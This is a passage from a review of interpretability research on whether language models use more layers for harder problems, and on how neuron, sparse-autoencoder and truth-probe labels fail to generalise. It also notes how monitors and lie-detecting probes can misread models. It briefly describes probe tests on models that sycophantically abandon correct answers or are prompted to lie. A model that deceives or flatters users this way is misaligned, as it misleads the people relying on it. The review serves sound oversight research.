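The simplest measure is the size of each layer's update. In the notation used earlier, layer l adds a(l) + f(l) to the residual stream h(l − 1), and its relative contribution is

length of [a(l) + f(l)] / length of h(l − 1)

Researchers also check the direction of a layer's update. An update that points the same way as the residual stream strengthens what is already there, while one that points the opposite way partly erases it. Neither size nor direction shows whether the update matters, because a small update can still determine which of two nearly equal answers the model gives. To measure the causal effect, researchers skip the layer and record how much the later layers or the output change.

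The logit lens takes the residual stream after a given layer and converts it directly into logits, skipping the remaining layers. If "grandson" already has the highest logit after layer 25 of 40, the last 15 layers weren't needed to find it. The answer might also have been present earlier in a form that this conversion can't read. The tuned lens addresses this by learning a separate translation for each layer. But it is trained to match the model's final output, so it may predict the answer before the model has computed it.

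Activation patching can also measure depth, and it provides the strongest evidence of the three methods. As in Nanda's test with John and Mary, researchers patch the residual stream at one layer and one token at a time to find the layer by which a word in the prompt has had its effect on the token where the model answers.

### Mathematics problems and chained questions

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) worked mostly with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. On ten school mathematics problems, the relative size of each layer's update dropped sharply around the middle of the network. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly changed what the model computed for later tokens, although it affected the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. They infer that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next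 word.

To compare easy and hard problems, they calculated a depth score,

d = Σ l × e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on the computation at later tokens. For a model with three layers whose effects are 5, 3 and 2, the score is (5 + 6 + 6) / 10 = 1.7. If a harder problem changed the effects to 4, 3 and 3, it would rise to 1.9. Csordás and colleagues calculated the score for the five difficulty levels of MATH and for questions that chain together a varying number of facts. It did not rise with either.

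In an experiment on individual sums, researchers replaced one token's vector, at one layer, with an uninformative average. If the model worked through a sum step by step, the numbers it needed last should keep affecting the answer into later layers. Instead, all the numbers stopped affecting the answer at about the same point, near the middle of the network.

This is fairly good evidence that Llama doesn't work through long calculations layer by layer. The depth score is a weaker test, because it used only 20 examples per level and counted only effects on later tokens, so it would miss a late layer that did more work on the current token. The result may also depend on the model, since Qwen 3 32B seemed to combine information across tokens only from about layer 40. In small transformers that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic, later steps of a calculation did use later layers,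 so the architecture allows it.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared three benchmarks: HellaSwag, which asks for a sensible continuation of an everyday description, GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and AIME24, from a high-school mathematics contest. They defined effective depth in three ways, as the layer where

- updates change from erasing the stream to strengthening it;
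- the gap between the logit lens's probabilities and the final ones falls below half its maximum;
- the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%.

The table gives the results for two of their twelve models.

| Model | Measure | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | Direction of updates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| | Gap in probabilities | 40 | 40 | 42 |
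| | Top-five overlap | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers) | Direction of updates | 43 | 46 | 46 |
| | Gap in probabilities | 60 | 57 | 59 |
| | Top-five overlap | 61 | 59 | 60 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth does not adapt to difficulty. But when they measure it by the direction of updates, it is one to four layers greater on AIME24 than on HellaSwag in seven of the twelve models, and smaller in none. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, which differ more purely in difficulty, it rises in three models and falls in four. The increase from HellaSwag to AIME24 therefore seems to come from the change of subject.

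The measures are also rough. For the smallest reasoning model, the second measure puts effective depth at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 1 on GSM8K and layer 24 on AIME24. With swings this large, it could easily miss a real difference of two or three layers. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the results are unstable.

### How averaging over an answer can hide an effect

Both studies combined measurements from many tokens of the answer, which could hide an increase in depth at a few of them. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens, of which five require calculation and the rest are words like "so" and "therefore". If those five tokens need 20 layers on an easy problem and 30 on a hard one, while the others need 20 on both, the average effective depth rises only from 20 to 20.25.

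A long written solution also breaks the problem into small steps. A contest problem may need many more steps than a school problem without any single step being harder, in which case no token would need more layers. To test whether harder problems use more layers, researchers need a task that the model must solve completely before it writes its first word.

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models and recorded the first layer at which the eventual output became the top prediction. That layer varied widely with the kind of token. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which have 32 layers each, it was around layer 5 on average for words like "the" and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. For facts that take three tokens to state, such as "New York City", the first token became Pythia's top prediction around layer 27,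 the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

In multiple-choice questions, the models first moved all the permitted answers to the top of the ranking and chose between them later. Gupta and colleagues confirmed these two phases by patching. They copied activations from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a question with the options A to D. Pythia still answered with a letter when they patched early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they patched later ones.

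The claim that complexity drives depth use, with easier tasks finishing in fewer layers, rests mostly on comparisons between different tokens or different stages of one answer, not between easy and hard versions of the same problem. Some of the correct early predictions may also be lucky guesses. More than three-quarters of Pythia's top predictions after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, and about 80% of those guesses later changed. A model that starts with "the" by default will be right early whenever the answer is "the", without having worked out the answer. This objection applies less to the results for facts, because "York" is unlikely to be a default guess, although it is easy to guess after "New".

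### Family stories with a one-word answer

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, built the kind of task that the earlier studies lacked. The model reads a chain of family relations and must name the relation between two people. One of their five-step stories, slightly reworded, goes like this:

- Stella is Kenneth's wife.
- Her son is Gregory.
- Gregory's son is Jim.
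- Jim's brother is Adrian.
- Adrian's brother is Juan.
- Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's

The next word should be "grandson". Every answer is one of 14 relations that take a single token, so the model can't write out intermediate steps. Curth and colleagues generated 100 stories for each length from 2 to 10 steps, with no distracting details. They tested models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama), ranging from about 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

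The first measurement used the logit lens at the last token of the prompt to record, at each layer, how often the top prediction was correct and how much probability went to family relations in general. In every model, family relations became readable around two-thirds of the way through the network. Most of the smaller models reached this point at the same layer for short and long stories. In the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

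That looks like adaptive use of depth, but differences in final accuracy could explain part of it. If accuracy rose in a straight line from zero at layer 20 to 80% at layer 28 for short stories and 20% for long ones, the short stories would pass 10% at layer 21 and the long ones at layer 24, even though both began to improve at the same layer. Comparing only stories that the model eventually gets right would help to separate the two explanations. The last layer isn't always the most accurate, either. Phi-4-Reasoning was right on up to 50% of ten-step stories at intermediate layers but on only 10% at the end, where it often produced a blank to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they didn't use the chat format the model was trained on.

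The second measurement used patching. They started with stories made up only of brothers and sisters, where the answer is "brother" or "sister", and changed one relation so that the answer became "uncle" or "aunt". Then they copied the activation at one token and one layer from the original story into the changed one and calculated

recovery = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed)

D is the logit of the model's original answer minus the logit of its new answer. If D is 3 for the original story, −3 for the changed one and 1.8 after patching, the recovery is (1.8 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.8 / 6 = 0.8. Negative recoveries count as 0.

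They measured recovery at two places, the changed word and the last token. At the changed word, recovery is 1 before the first layer and falls once later tokens have picked up the information, because restoring the word then comes too late. At the last token, recovery starts near 0 and reaches 1 when all the information about the changed word has arrived. The model moves and combines the information in the layers in between.

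In longer stories, recovery at the changed word generally fell at an earlier layer, so the models started passing the information on sooner. Recovery at the last token also tended to rise earlier, which looks more like a shift towards earlier layers than the use of more layers. When Curth and colleagues repeated the test on stories with more varied relations, the information still left the changed word earlier but did not reach the last token earlier. Only this second result clearly supports their conclusion that longer chains use more layers.

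The number of steps is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In the story about Kenneth, the answer is already "grandson" when the reader gets to Jim, and the two brothers after him don't change it. A story made up only of siblings needs little more reasoning with ten steps than with two. The patching results may therefore reflect the length of the text more than the number of relations the model has to combine.

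For pretrained models, the evidence that harder problems use more layers is limited to two findings. The answer appears several layers later in some of the larger models, and information starts to move earlier. Even this delay could matter for monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's answer at the layer where it appears for short stories would sometimes read it too soon for long ones.

### A clearer effect after fine-tuning

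Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories in two ways. One changed only the attention heads, by adding small matrices (a method called LoRA), and the other changed all the weights. Both used 1,000 training stories and rewarded the models only for the final word. To keep the models from memorising families, they replaced the names with labels such as "Person3", and the test stories combined relations in ways that did not occur in training.

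| Models | Early readout | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Several layers later for longer stories in some larger models | Information starts to move earlier in longer stories |
| Fine-tuned, attention heads only | Same layers for all lengths | Starts earlier and finishes later in longer stories |
| Fine-tuned, all weights | Later for longer stories, mainly in larger models | The same, across many more layers |

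All the models learned the task. Those with all their weights changed showed the clearest evidence of adaptive depth, but they lost their general ability to produce language, while those with only the attention heads changed kept it. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model needs its first layers to interpret the words and can't use them to work out family relations. This would also help explain why pretrained models adapt their depth so little.

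The fully trained models did worse on stories of 11 to 15 steps, and the others didn't. The fully trained models may have already been using all their layers on the lengths they were trained on, leaving none for longer stories. They may also have overfitted, since such heavy training on 1,000 stories made them forget everything else. The longer stories are also not a pure test of reasoning, because with only three generations in a family, stories can only reach these lengths by adding more siblings.

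Csordás and colleagues had much less success when they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. The depth score rose, but mainly because of the last one or two tokens before the answer, and they concluded that fine-tuning might not fundamentally change a pretrained model's behaviour. Training on the answers alone doesn't explain the difference, because they tried that too. Curth and colleagues used smaller models and a learning rate ten times higher, and probably overwrote more of what the models had learned before. Whether a transformer uses more layers on harder problems seems to depend at least as much on its training as on the problems.

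The fine-tuned models also solved part of the problem before the end of the story. Patching showed that each relation word picked up information about the relations before it, as if the model kept a running answer. A longer story has more relation words, and the same layers run on each one, so the model can do some of the extra work further along in the text instead of in later layers.

### Heads that register difficulty

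None of these measurements identifies components that respond to difficulty itself. Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, looked for them among the 28 attention heads in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They first trained a linear probe to predict the difficulty of mathematics problems, on a scale that humans had labelled, from the model's final vector h at the end of the problem:

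predicted difficulty = w · h + b

They then kept the output of one head at a time, removed the others, and measured how far that output pointed along w. Heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 scored higher on problems at level 9 than at level 3, while heads 10 to 13 scored lower.

To test these heads, Lee and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the "easy" heads by 0.1 and those of the "hard" heads by 2.0. The probe's estimate for level 3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. When they swapped the two factors, it fell to 1.6. For level 9 problems, the estimate rose from 9.6 to 10.2 with the original factors and fell to 7.1 with the swapped ones.

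This result is less impressive than it looks because the paper uses the same probe to choose the heads and to measure the effect. Doubling the heads that push the probe's estimate up will push it up further. The paper also includes a stricter check, which chooses the heads on one set of problems and trains a new probe on another. The table shows how much the new probe's estimate changed.

| Heads scaled | Intended effect | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek distilled model | Llama |
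|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Lower | −0.135 | −0.653 | −0.273 |
| Random | Lower | −0.370 | −0.073 | +0.010 |
| Similar in size of activation | Lower | −0.158 | +0.537 | −0.056 |
| Selected | Higher | −0.045 | +0.379 | +0.003 |
| Random | Higher | −0.139 | +0.039 | −0.082 |
| Similar in size of activation | Higher | +0.064 | +0.833 | −0.030 |

In Qwen, the random control heads lowered the estimate more than the selected heads did, and scaling the selected heads to raise the estimate lowered it slightly instead. Lee and colleagues write that the control heads had substantially weaker or opposite effects, but their figures for Qwen don't support this. The evidence that the selected heads can lower the estimate is better in the other two models.

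It is also unclear how much the probe is detecting difficulty itself. In Qwen, the probe's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human labels, but this fell to 0.10 after the researchers controlled for the problem's length and topic and the model's uncertainty about its first token. With the same controls, the correlations in the other two models were higher, at 0.43 and 0.29.

A head can reliably register difficulty without doing any of the additional work that a hard problem requires. A head in the last layer is unlikely to direct that work within the same token, since only that layer's neurons and the final conversion into logits come after it. It can affect the computation for later tokens only by changing which word the model writes next, which might lead the model to begin a longer solution or end its attempt sooner.

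Lee and colleagues did find effects on answer length, but in inconsistent directions. In their first experiment, making problems seem harder to Qwen shortened its answers by 3% to 15%. In the stricter experiment, making problems seem easier also shortened them, by 108 tokens on average.

A contrast between hard and easy problems, like the reasoning localiser of AlKhamissi and colleagues, would select both heads that do the additional work and heads that only register difficulty. Researchers could tell them apart by ablating each group on problems that the model normally solves. Ablating the heads that do the additional work should make the model fail mainly on the hard problems. If the other group is ablated, the model might write a different amount but should still be able to do each step.

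### What reasoning training changes

Hu and colleagues found no sign that reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering, use their layers differently from other language models. They compared Qwen models with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On AIME24, the effective depth of the 14-billion-parameter model was layer 30 both before and after this training when measured by the direction of updates, and it differed by one layer on each of the other two measures. Hu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models do better because they can work over a longer text, not because they compute more at each token.

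There is some evidence that individual heads change roles. When Lee and colleagues repeated their analysis on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek version of Qwen, heads 10 to 13 had switched from easy problems to hard ones, and several others had partly changed. But Lee and colleagues compared this model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and according to Hu and colleagues it derives from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two models compared therefore also differ in their mathematical and instruction training, so the reversal may have nothing to do with learning to reason. The heads' original roles in Qwen also failed the stricter check, so it isn't certain that they had stable roles to reverse.

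### More tokens instead of more layers

A model can add much more computation by writing more tokens than by using more layers. If a 48-layer model normally settles an easy answer by layer 30, using every layer on a hard problem adds only 18. If it writes 500 tokens of reasoning first, it runs 24,000 layers in total, 48 for each token. Each written token also goes back in at the first layer, so a result that took all 48 layers to compute can become the starting point for another 48.

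The length of the reasoning does follow difficulty, at least as people experience it. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, Fedorenko and others, 2025) compared the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote with the time people needed for the same problems, across seven tasks. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the two measures had an average correlation of 0.57 across problems within a task, and that their task averages had a correlation of 0.97.

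Some of this could come from the length of the question, because people need more time to read a long one and models may also write more about it. In a later study, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the length of the problem alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. The partial correlation, which removes the influence of length, is

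r(TH·L) = (r(TH) − r(TL) × r(HL)) / √[(1 − r(TL)²)(1 − r(HL)²)]

where T is the number of reasoning tokens, H the human response time and L the length of the problem. If length had a correlation of 0.67 with both of the others, an original correlation of 0.57 would shrink to about 0.22. The study used this kind of correction, and for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the relationship remained highly significant. Length therefore doesn't explain all of it.

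Vankov and colleagues raised a different objection in a published reply, which Hu and Wang summarise. They changed GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort, a setting meant to control how much it writes, and found almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks. The model also wrote at length about problems as simple as 2 + 2. They concluded that the number of tokens may reflect a learned habit of wordiness rather than effort adjusted to the problem. Another critic, Dujmović, pointed out that two systems can behave alike without working alike, as a bird and a car both move. The original team replied that they claimed the two systems were similar only in how much processing problems require, not in the steps of the computation.

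Hu and Wang repeated the comparison with two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings. The correlations with human response times barely changed between settings, which they see as a sign that the relationship is robust. But the setting also barely changed how much the models wrote, with almost no difference on arithmetic, so stable correlations are expected. They don't show what would happen if a model actually had to reason less.

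Their comparison of easy and hard sums is more useful. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more when a problem had a carry, more digits, a third number or subtraction instead of addition. Not all of these differences were statistically significant, but general wordiness is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. This doesn't show that the models needed the extra tokens to solve the harder problems, though. A model could learn that problems with carries usually come with longer solutions and write one whether or not it needs to. The best test would be to cut the reasoning short and see whether accuracy falls first on the harder sums.

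A model can write out its reasoning and still rely on deeper layers for some of the tokens. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the share of tokens in a piece of reasoning whose predictions settle only in the deeper layers. Across four mathematics and science benchmarks and several reasoning models, a higher share was associated with greater accuracy. The importance of layers therefore seems to vary within one piece of reasoning, and an average over the whole text would tend to hide this. Because the share rises with accuracy, it can't simply be used as a measure of difficulty.

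The shift from layers to tokens changes where to look for a function. Researchers found most of the circuits discussed so far at the last token before a one-word answer. A reasoning model may have worked out the answer hundreds of tokens earlier, and at the last token it may only copy what it has already written. Researchers could then find the same heads at that token for easy and hard problems, even if the model reached the two answers in different ways.

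## Neurons and features whose apparent meaning depends on the dataset

Circuit research starts from a task and searches for the components that carry it out. Researchers can also start from a neuron or a direction in activation space, collect the inputs that activate it most, and look for what those inputs have in common. If the top ten sentences for a neuron are all about cricket, they label it a cricket neuron. They then apply the label to every input the model could receive, although their evidence is ten sentences from one dataset.

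### One BERT neuron in three kinds of text

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested labels of this kind. BERT is a language model from 2018 that converts sentences into vectors instead of continuing them. The researchers gave it 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. BERT's last layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. For randomly selected neurons, annotators then read the ten sentences in a dataset that activated each one most.

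Neuron 221 seemed to have a different meaning in each dataset. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. In a Wikipedia dataset, they began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase or a pocket.

Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, compared with only 14% of randomly drawn sets, so they were not just imagining patterns. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, so a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets, and one set could contain several. That average seems to come from a small sample, since the annotators read only 25 sets for neurons.

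Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by how BERT arranges sentences in its vector space. Similar sentences have similar vectors, so the ten sentences that activate a neuron most tend to resemble one another. The datasets also occupy different regions of the space. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.9 on questions about songs, 0.8 on sentences that start with a date, and 0.1 on everything else. Quora has many song questions and Wikipedia has many sentences that start with a date, so the neuron would get a different label from each dataset. Merging the datasets wouldn't help much, because song questions would fill the top ten and hide the neuron's response to dates.

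The top ten Quora questions are only 0.006% of that dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked at the whole range of activations and found some patterns that held across datasets. They divided each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs had a steady trend. About 1.6% had the same trend in all four datasets, compared with roughly 0.06% expected if the trends in different datasets were unrelated. Some neurons therefore track something general, though the words involved are mostly common ones like "can" and "is".

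Neurons that promote one particular next word may also be safer to label. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that they should behave consistently in any context, and notes that their top examples came from at least two sources of text. Two sources are not many, given that neuron 221 showed its first contradiction across only two.

### Facts and the wording of the question

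In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that a language model stores a fact in a few MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Several methods for editing facts build on this idea. If the idea is right, researchers should find the same neurons when they ask for the same fact in different words.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on three models with a dataset of facts that each come in several wordings. They found the knowledge neurons separately for each wording and calculated

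consistency = neurons found for more than one wording / neurons found for any wording

For example, if three wordings yield the neurons {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G, H}, only one of the eight neurons, A, appears more than once, so the score is 1/8. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if its score fell below a cut-off. They used three methods for finding neurons and two cut-offs, one fixed and one that an algorithm chose to separate high scores from low ones.

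| Model | Inconsistent facts, by each method | Inconsistent by all three methods | By all three, with the algorithm's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 44–47% | 42% | 53% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 60–61% | 55% | 70% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 82–85% | 77% | 70% |

The proportions depend on the cut-off, but even facts above the fixed cut-off had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.25. At least three-quarters of the neurons found for a typical "consistent" fact therefore appeared for just one wording. Some of this variation is probably noise, and a baseline for trivial changes of wording would help estimate how much. All three methods are versions of integrated gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error.

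The editing experiments are more convincing. Chen and colleagues tried to erase facts by setting the weights of their knowledge neurons to zero. The table shows the results for LLaMA3-8B, with scores between 0 and 1. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons erased | Success on the same wording | Success on other wordings | Unrelated answers preserved | Rise in perplexity |
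|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | For one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent | For one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent | For all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording barely changed the model's answers to the others. Erasing the neurons for every wording worked better but did a lot of damage elsewhere. A compromise that favoured neurons active across wordings scored 0.30 on other wordings and raised perplexity by only 9%.

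Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, a property they call query localization, and that attention selects which neurons the model uses. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for one wording, the activations of that wording's neurons fell, but those of the neurons for other wordings hardly changed.

This looks like substitution, but it doesn't show that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each wording. The attention heads and earlier layers might retrieve the fact in the same way each time and then pass it through different neurons. The neurons found are also only part of the mechanism, since erasing them succeeded about a third of the time even on the original wording. Some neurons are more stable than these results suggest. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies, including their own, that found some knowledge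 neurons shared between languages and others specific to one language.

### Single neurons with non-linear effects

A label such as "supports French translation" also assumes that more activation means more support. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, found that this is often wrong. They added fixed amounts to a few neurons to make models perform tasks, such as translating a word into French, without worked examples in the prompt. In their work, a neuron is a single number in the output of an attention head.

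They first used a gradient, much as attribution patching does, to estimate how adding to each neuron's activation would change the logit of the correct French word. The amount to add was the average difference between the neuron's activation with ten worked examples and with none. They then tested neurons from the 16 with the highest estimates in Llama 3.2 3B. Some of these lowered the logit, although the estimate predicted a rise. The logit also did not change in proportion to the amount added. For pairs of neurons in different layers, the best result sometimes required a different strength for each neuron, so the effect of one depended on the other.

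These curves come from one task in one model, but the consequences were broader. Ernst and colleagues developed a procedure that repeatedly re-estimates the effects and adjusts which neurons it uses and their strengths. The table shows average accuracy with 64 neurons on six tasks where the answer isn't in the prompt.

| Model | No intervention | Neurons chosen from one estimate | Neurons and strengths refined |
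|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The experiments suggest how a neuron's label could fail on harder inputs, although they did not vary difficulty. If a hard prompt changes the activation of a neuron or its partners, the neuron's effect could shrink or reverse even though the neuron and circuit are the same. The results show that these neurons can trigger a task, but not that the model normally uses them to perform it.

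In a second experiment, Ernst and colleagues found 256 neurons for each of 150 concepts that Gemma-2 9B could work into its writing. The same 81 neurons appeared in more than 80% of these sets. Anyone who had studied only one concept might have labelled them as neurons for that concept, although they probably help steer almost any text. The remaining neurons were more specific. When the researchers grouped concepts by how much their neuron sets overlapped, most groups contained concepts with related meanings.

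### Features that a more specific feature absorbs

Part of the trouble with neurons is that networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons, by giving the features overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that researchers train to pull these features apart. It converts an activation vector a into a much longer list f, then tries to rebuild the original from it:

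f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of f are called latents, and each has its own direction in W_dec. Training penalises the difference between â and a. It also penalises activity in the latents, so that only a few are active at once. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature that a person can name.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed that the penalty on activity causes errors when one feature implies another. The word "short" always starts with S. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activation to rebuild is p + c. The autoencoder can do this in two ways:

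- It can activate a latent for p and a latent for c, each with strength 1, for a total activity of 2.
- It can learn one latent that points along p + c and activate it with strength √2, for a total activity of about 1.41.

Both rebuild the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower training loss, so training favours it. The "starts with S" latent then remains active on other words that start with S but is inactive on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. In artificial data with four known features, the autoencoder found all four when they occurred independently. When one feature could occur only together with another, more general one, the latent for the general feature was inactive whenever the specific feature was present. It was therefore inactive in a fifth of the cases where it should have been active.

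They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. In an autoencoder for layer 3, latent 6510 was active on most tokens that start with S, and a researcher who checked its top activations would probably have labelled it "starts with S". But it was inactive on "short". Latent 1085 was active on variants of that word. Its direction had a similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a linear probe had found, about a fifth of the similarity for latent 6510. But on "short" it was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it supplied about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 usually does.

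To test whether the model used this information, Chanin and colleagues ablated latent 1085 while the model named the word's first letter. This had a much larger effect than ablating any other latent. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before ablating the latent, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The latent therefore provided the first letter, which its label, "short", does not suggest.

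Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds published by other researchers, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. The count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latents are completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. The method also works only up to layer 17, because after that the model has moved information about the first letter to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests for autoencoders, avoids this limit by comparing latents with the probe's direction instead of ablating them. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of related concepts.

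Absorption differs from the changes with knowledge neurons because it is a gap in the autoencoder's description of the model and does not require anything inside the model to have moved. The probe could still detect the first letter of "short" from Gemma's activations, and the model could still spell the word.

### Directions for truth on new tasks

Probes learn a direction from labelled examples, so their training has no activity penalty that could cause absorption, but the training data can still be too narrow. Much of the research on this problem concerns truth, partly because a reliable truth direction could serve as a lie detector. Some probes are meant to detect whether a statement in the prompt is true, and others whether the model's own answer is correct.

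The usual score is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that always gets the order backwards gives 0.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Hadas Orgad and colleagues, 2024) studied probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), Orgad and colleagues found that these probes often failed in other domains, and argued against a single notion of truth in the model. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) also reports that such probes generally fail on other tasks, with exceptions for some pairs of tasks.

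More data of the same kind doesn't seem to solve this. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions to predict whether a model would answer correctly. The probe did well with as few as 160 questions, and 2,560 worked as well as the full 48,540. On school mathematics problems, it stayed close to chance no matter how many trivia questions it was trained on.

Trivia and mathematics differ in subject as well as difficulty. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) separates difficulty from subject better by making statements harder within one subject. The simplest statements place one city in a country. Harder ones add a negation, combine two facts, or give the exact number of cities in a list that are in Germany. A separate series has equations with one, two or three operations. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

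| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts, layers 4 to 10 | Negated facts | About 0 |
| Counts in lists of two cities | Counts in lists of five | 0.57 |
| Counts in lists of five cities | Counts in lists of five | 0.82 |
| Equations with two operations | Equations with three | Below 0.65 |
| Equations with one operation | Simple, negated and paired facts | 0.96 |

The failure on negated facts depended on the layer. Probes from layers 4 to 10 were almost perfect on simple facts but classified negated ones backwards, so they had apparently learned something other than truth. Probes from middle layers worked on both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success on negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe, but it sets a low bar by counting any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success.

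The failure on longer lists is more serious. A list of two can be checked one city at a time, but a list of five requires the model to keep count. A probe trained on lists of five scores 0.82, so some information about truth is present, but the probe trained on lists of two misses most of it. The explanation is less clear for equations with three operations. Wrong answers were within 10 of the right one, so a model that had only estimated the result, for example with neurons that each respond most strongly to a range of numbers, couldn't tell them apart. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could judge the statements correctly, so some probes may have failed because there was little information about truth to find. They also acknowledge that harder statements were longer.

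The truth direction also depended on the prompt. For simple facts, the direction found when the prompt first asked if the statement was correct was nearly at right angles to the one found without that question. But different wordings of the question produced closely aligned directions.

### Evidence for a general direction

The last row of the table shows that some probes do transfer well, even from equations to facts about cities. Ying and colleagues found much more transfer than most earlier work. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one of these generalised well to the others. (They had chosen the layer and type of probe for good transfer among these five, which would flatter the result somewhat.)

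The same probes scored about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model gave up its own answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as lies. The second test partly changes what the probes have to detect, because a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 on it.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all these domains together, it performed well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones, and that a probe trained on one domain finds a mixture of them. Such a mixture can fail in another domain. Suppose true statements have +1 on a general direction in every domain, and +1 on a second direction in domain A but −1 on it in domain B. False statements have the opposite values. A probe that adds the first value to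 twice the second gives true statements 3 in A and −1 in B, and false statements −3 in A and 1 in B. If positive scores count as true, the probe classifies every statement correctly in A and incorrectly in B, even though it includes the general direction. Training on both domains would teach it to ignore the second value.

Ying and colleagues also report a formula that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe will transfer (R² = 0.98). For a probe w_A and a probe w_B trained on the test domain, it is

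similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

where Σ is the covariance of the test data. This is the same as the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test data. The probe trained on that domain is nearly perfect there, so it isn't surprising that others do well when they agree with it. The formula helps to explain failures, but it can't warn anyone about a new domain, because calculating it requires labelled examples from that domain.

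The general direction seems more useful for reading a model than for changing it. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it answered factual questions. The effects were all small, but most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for the right answer, while the general direction reduced it.

### What this means for a monitor trained on easy cases

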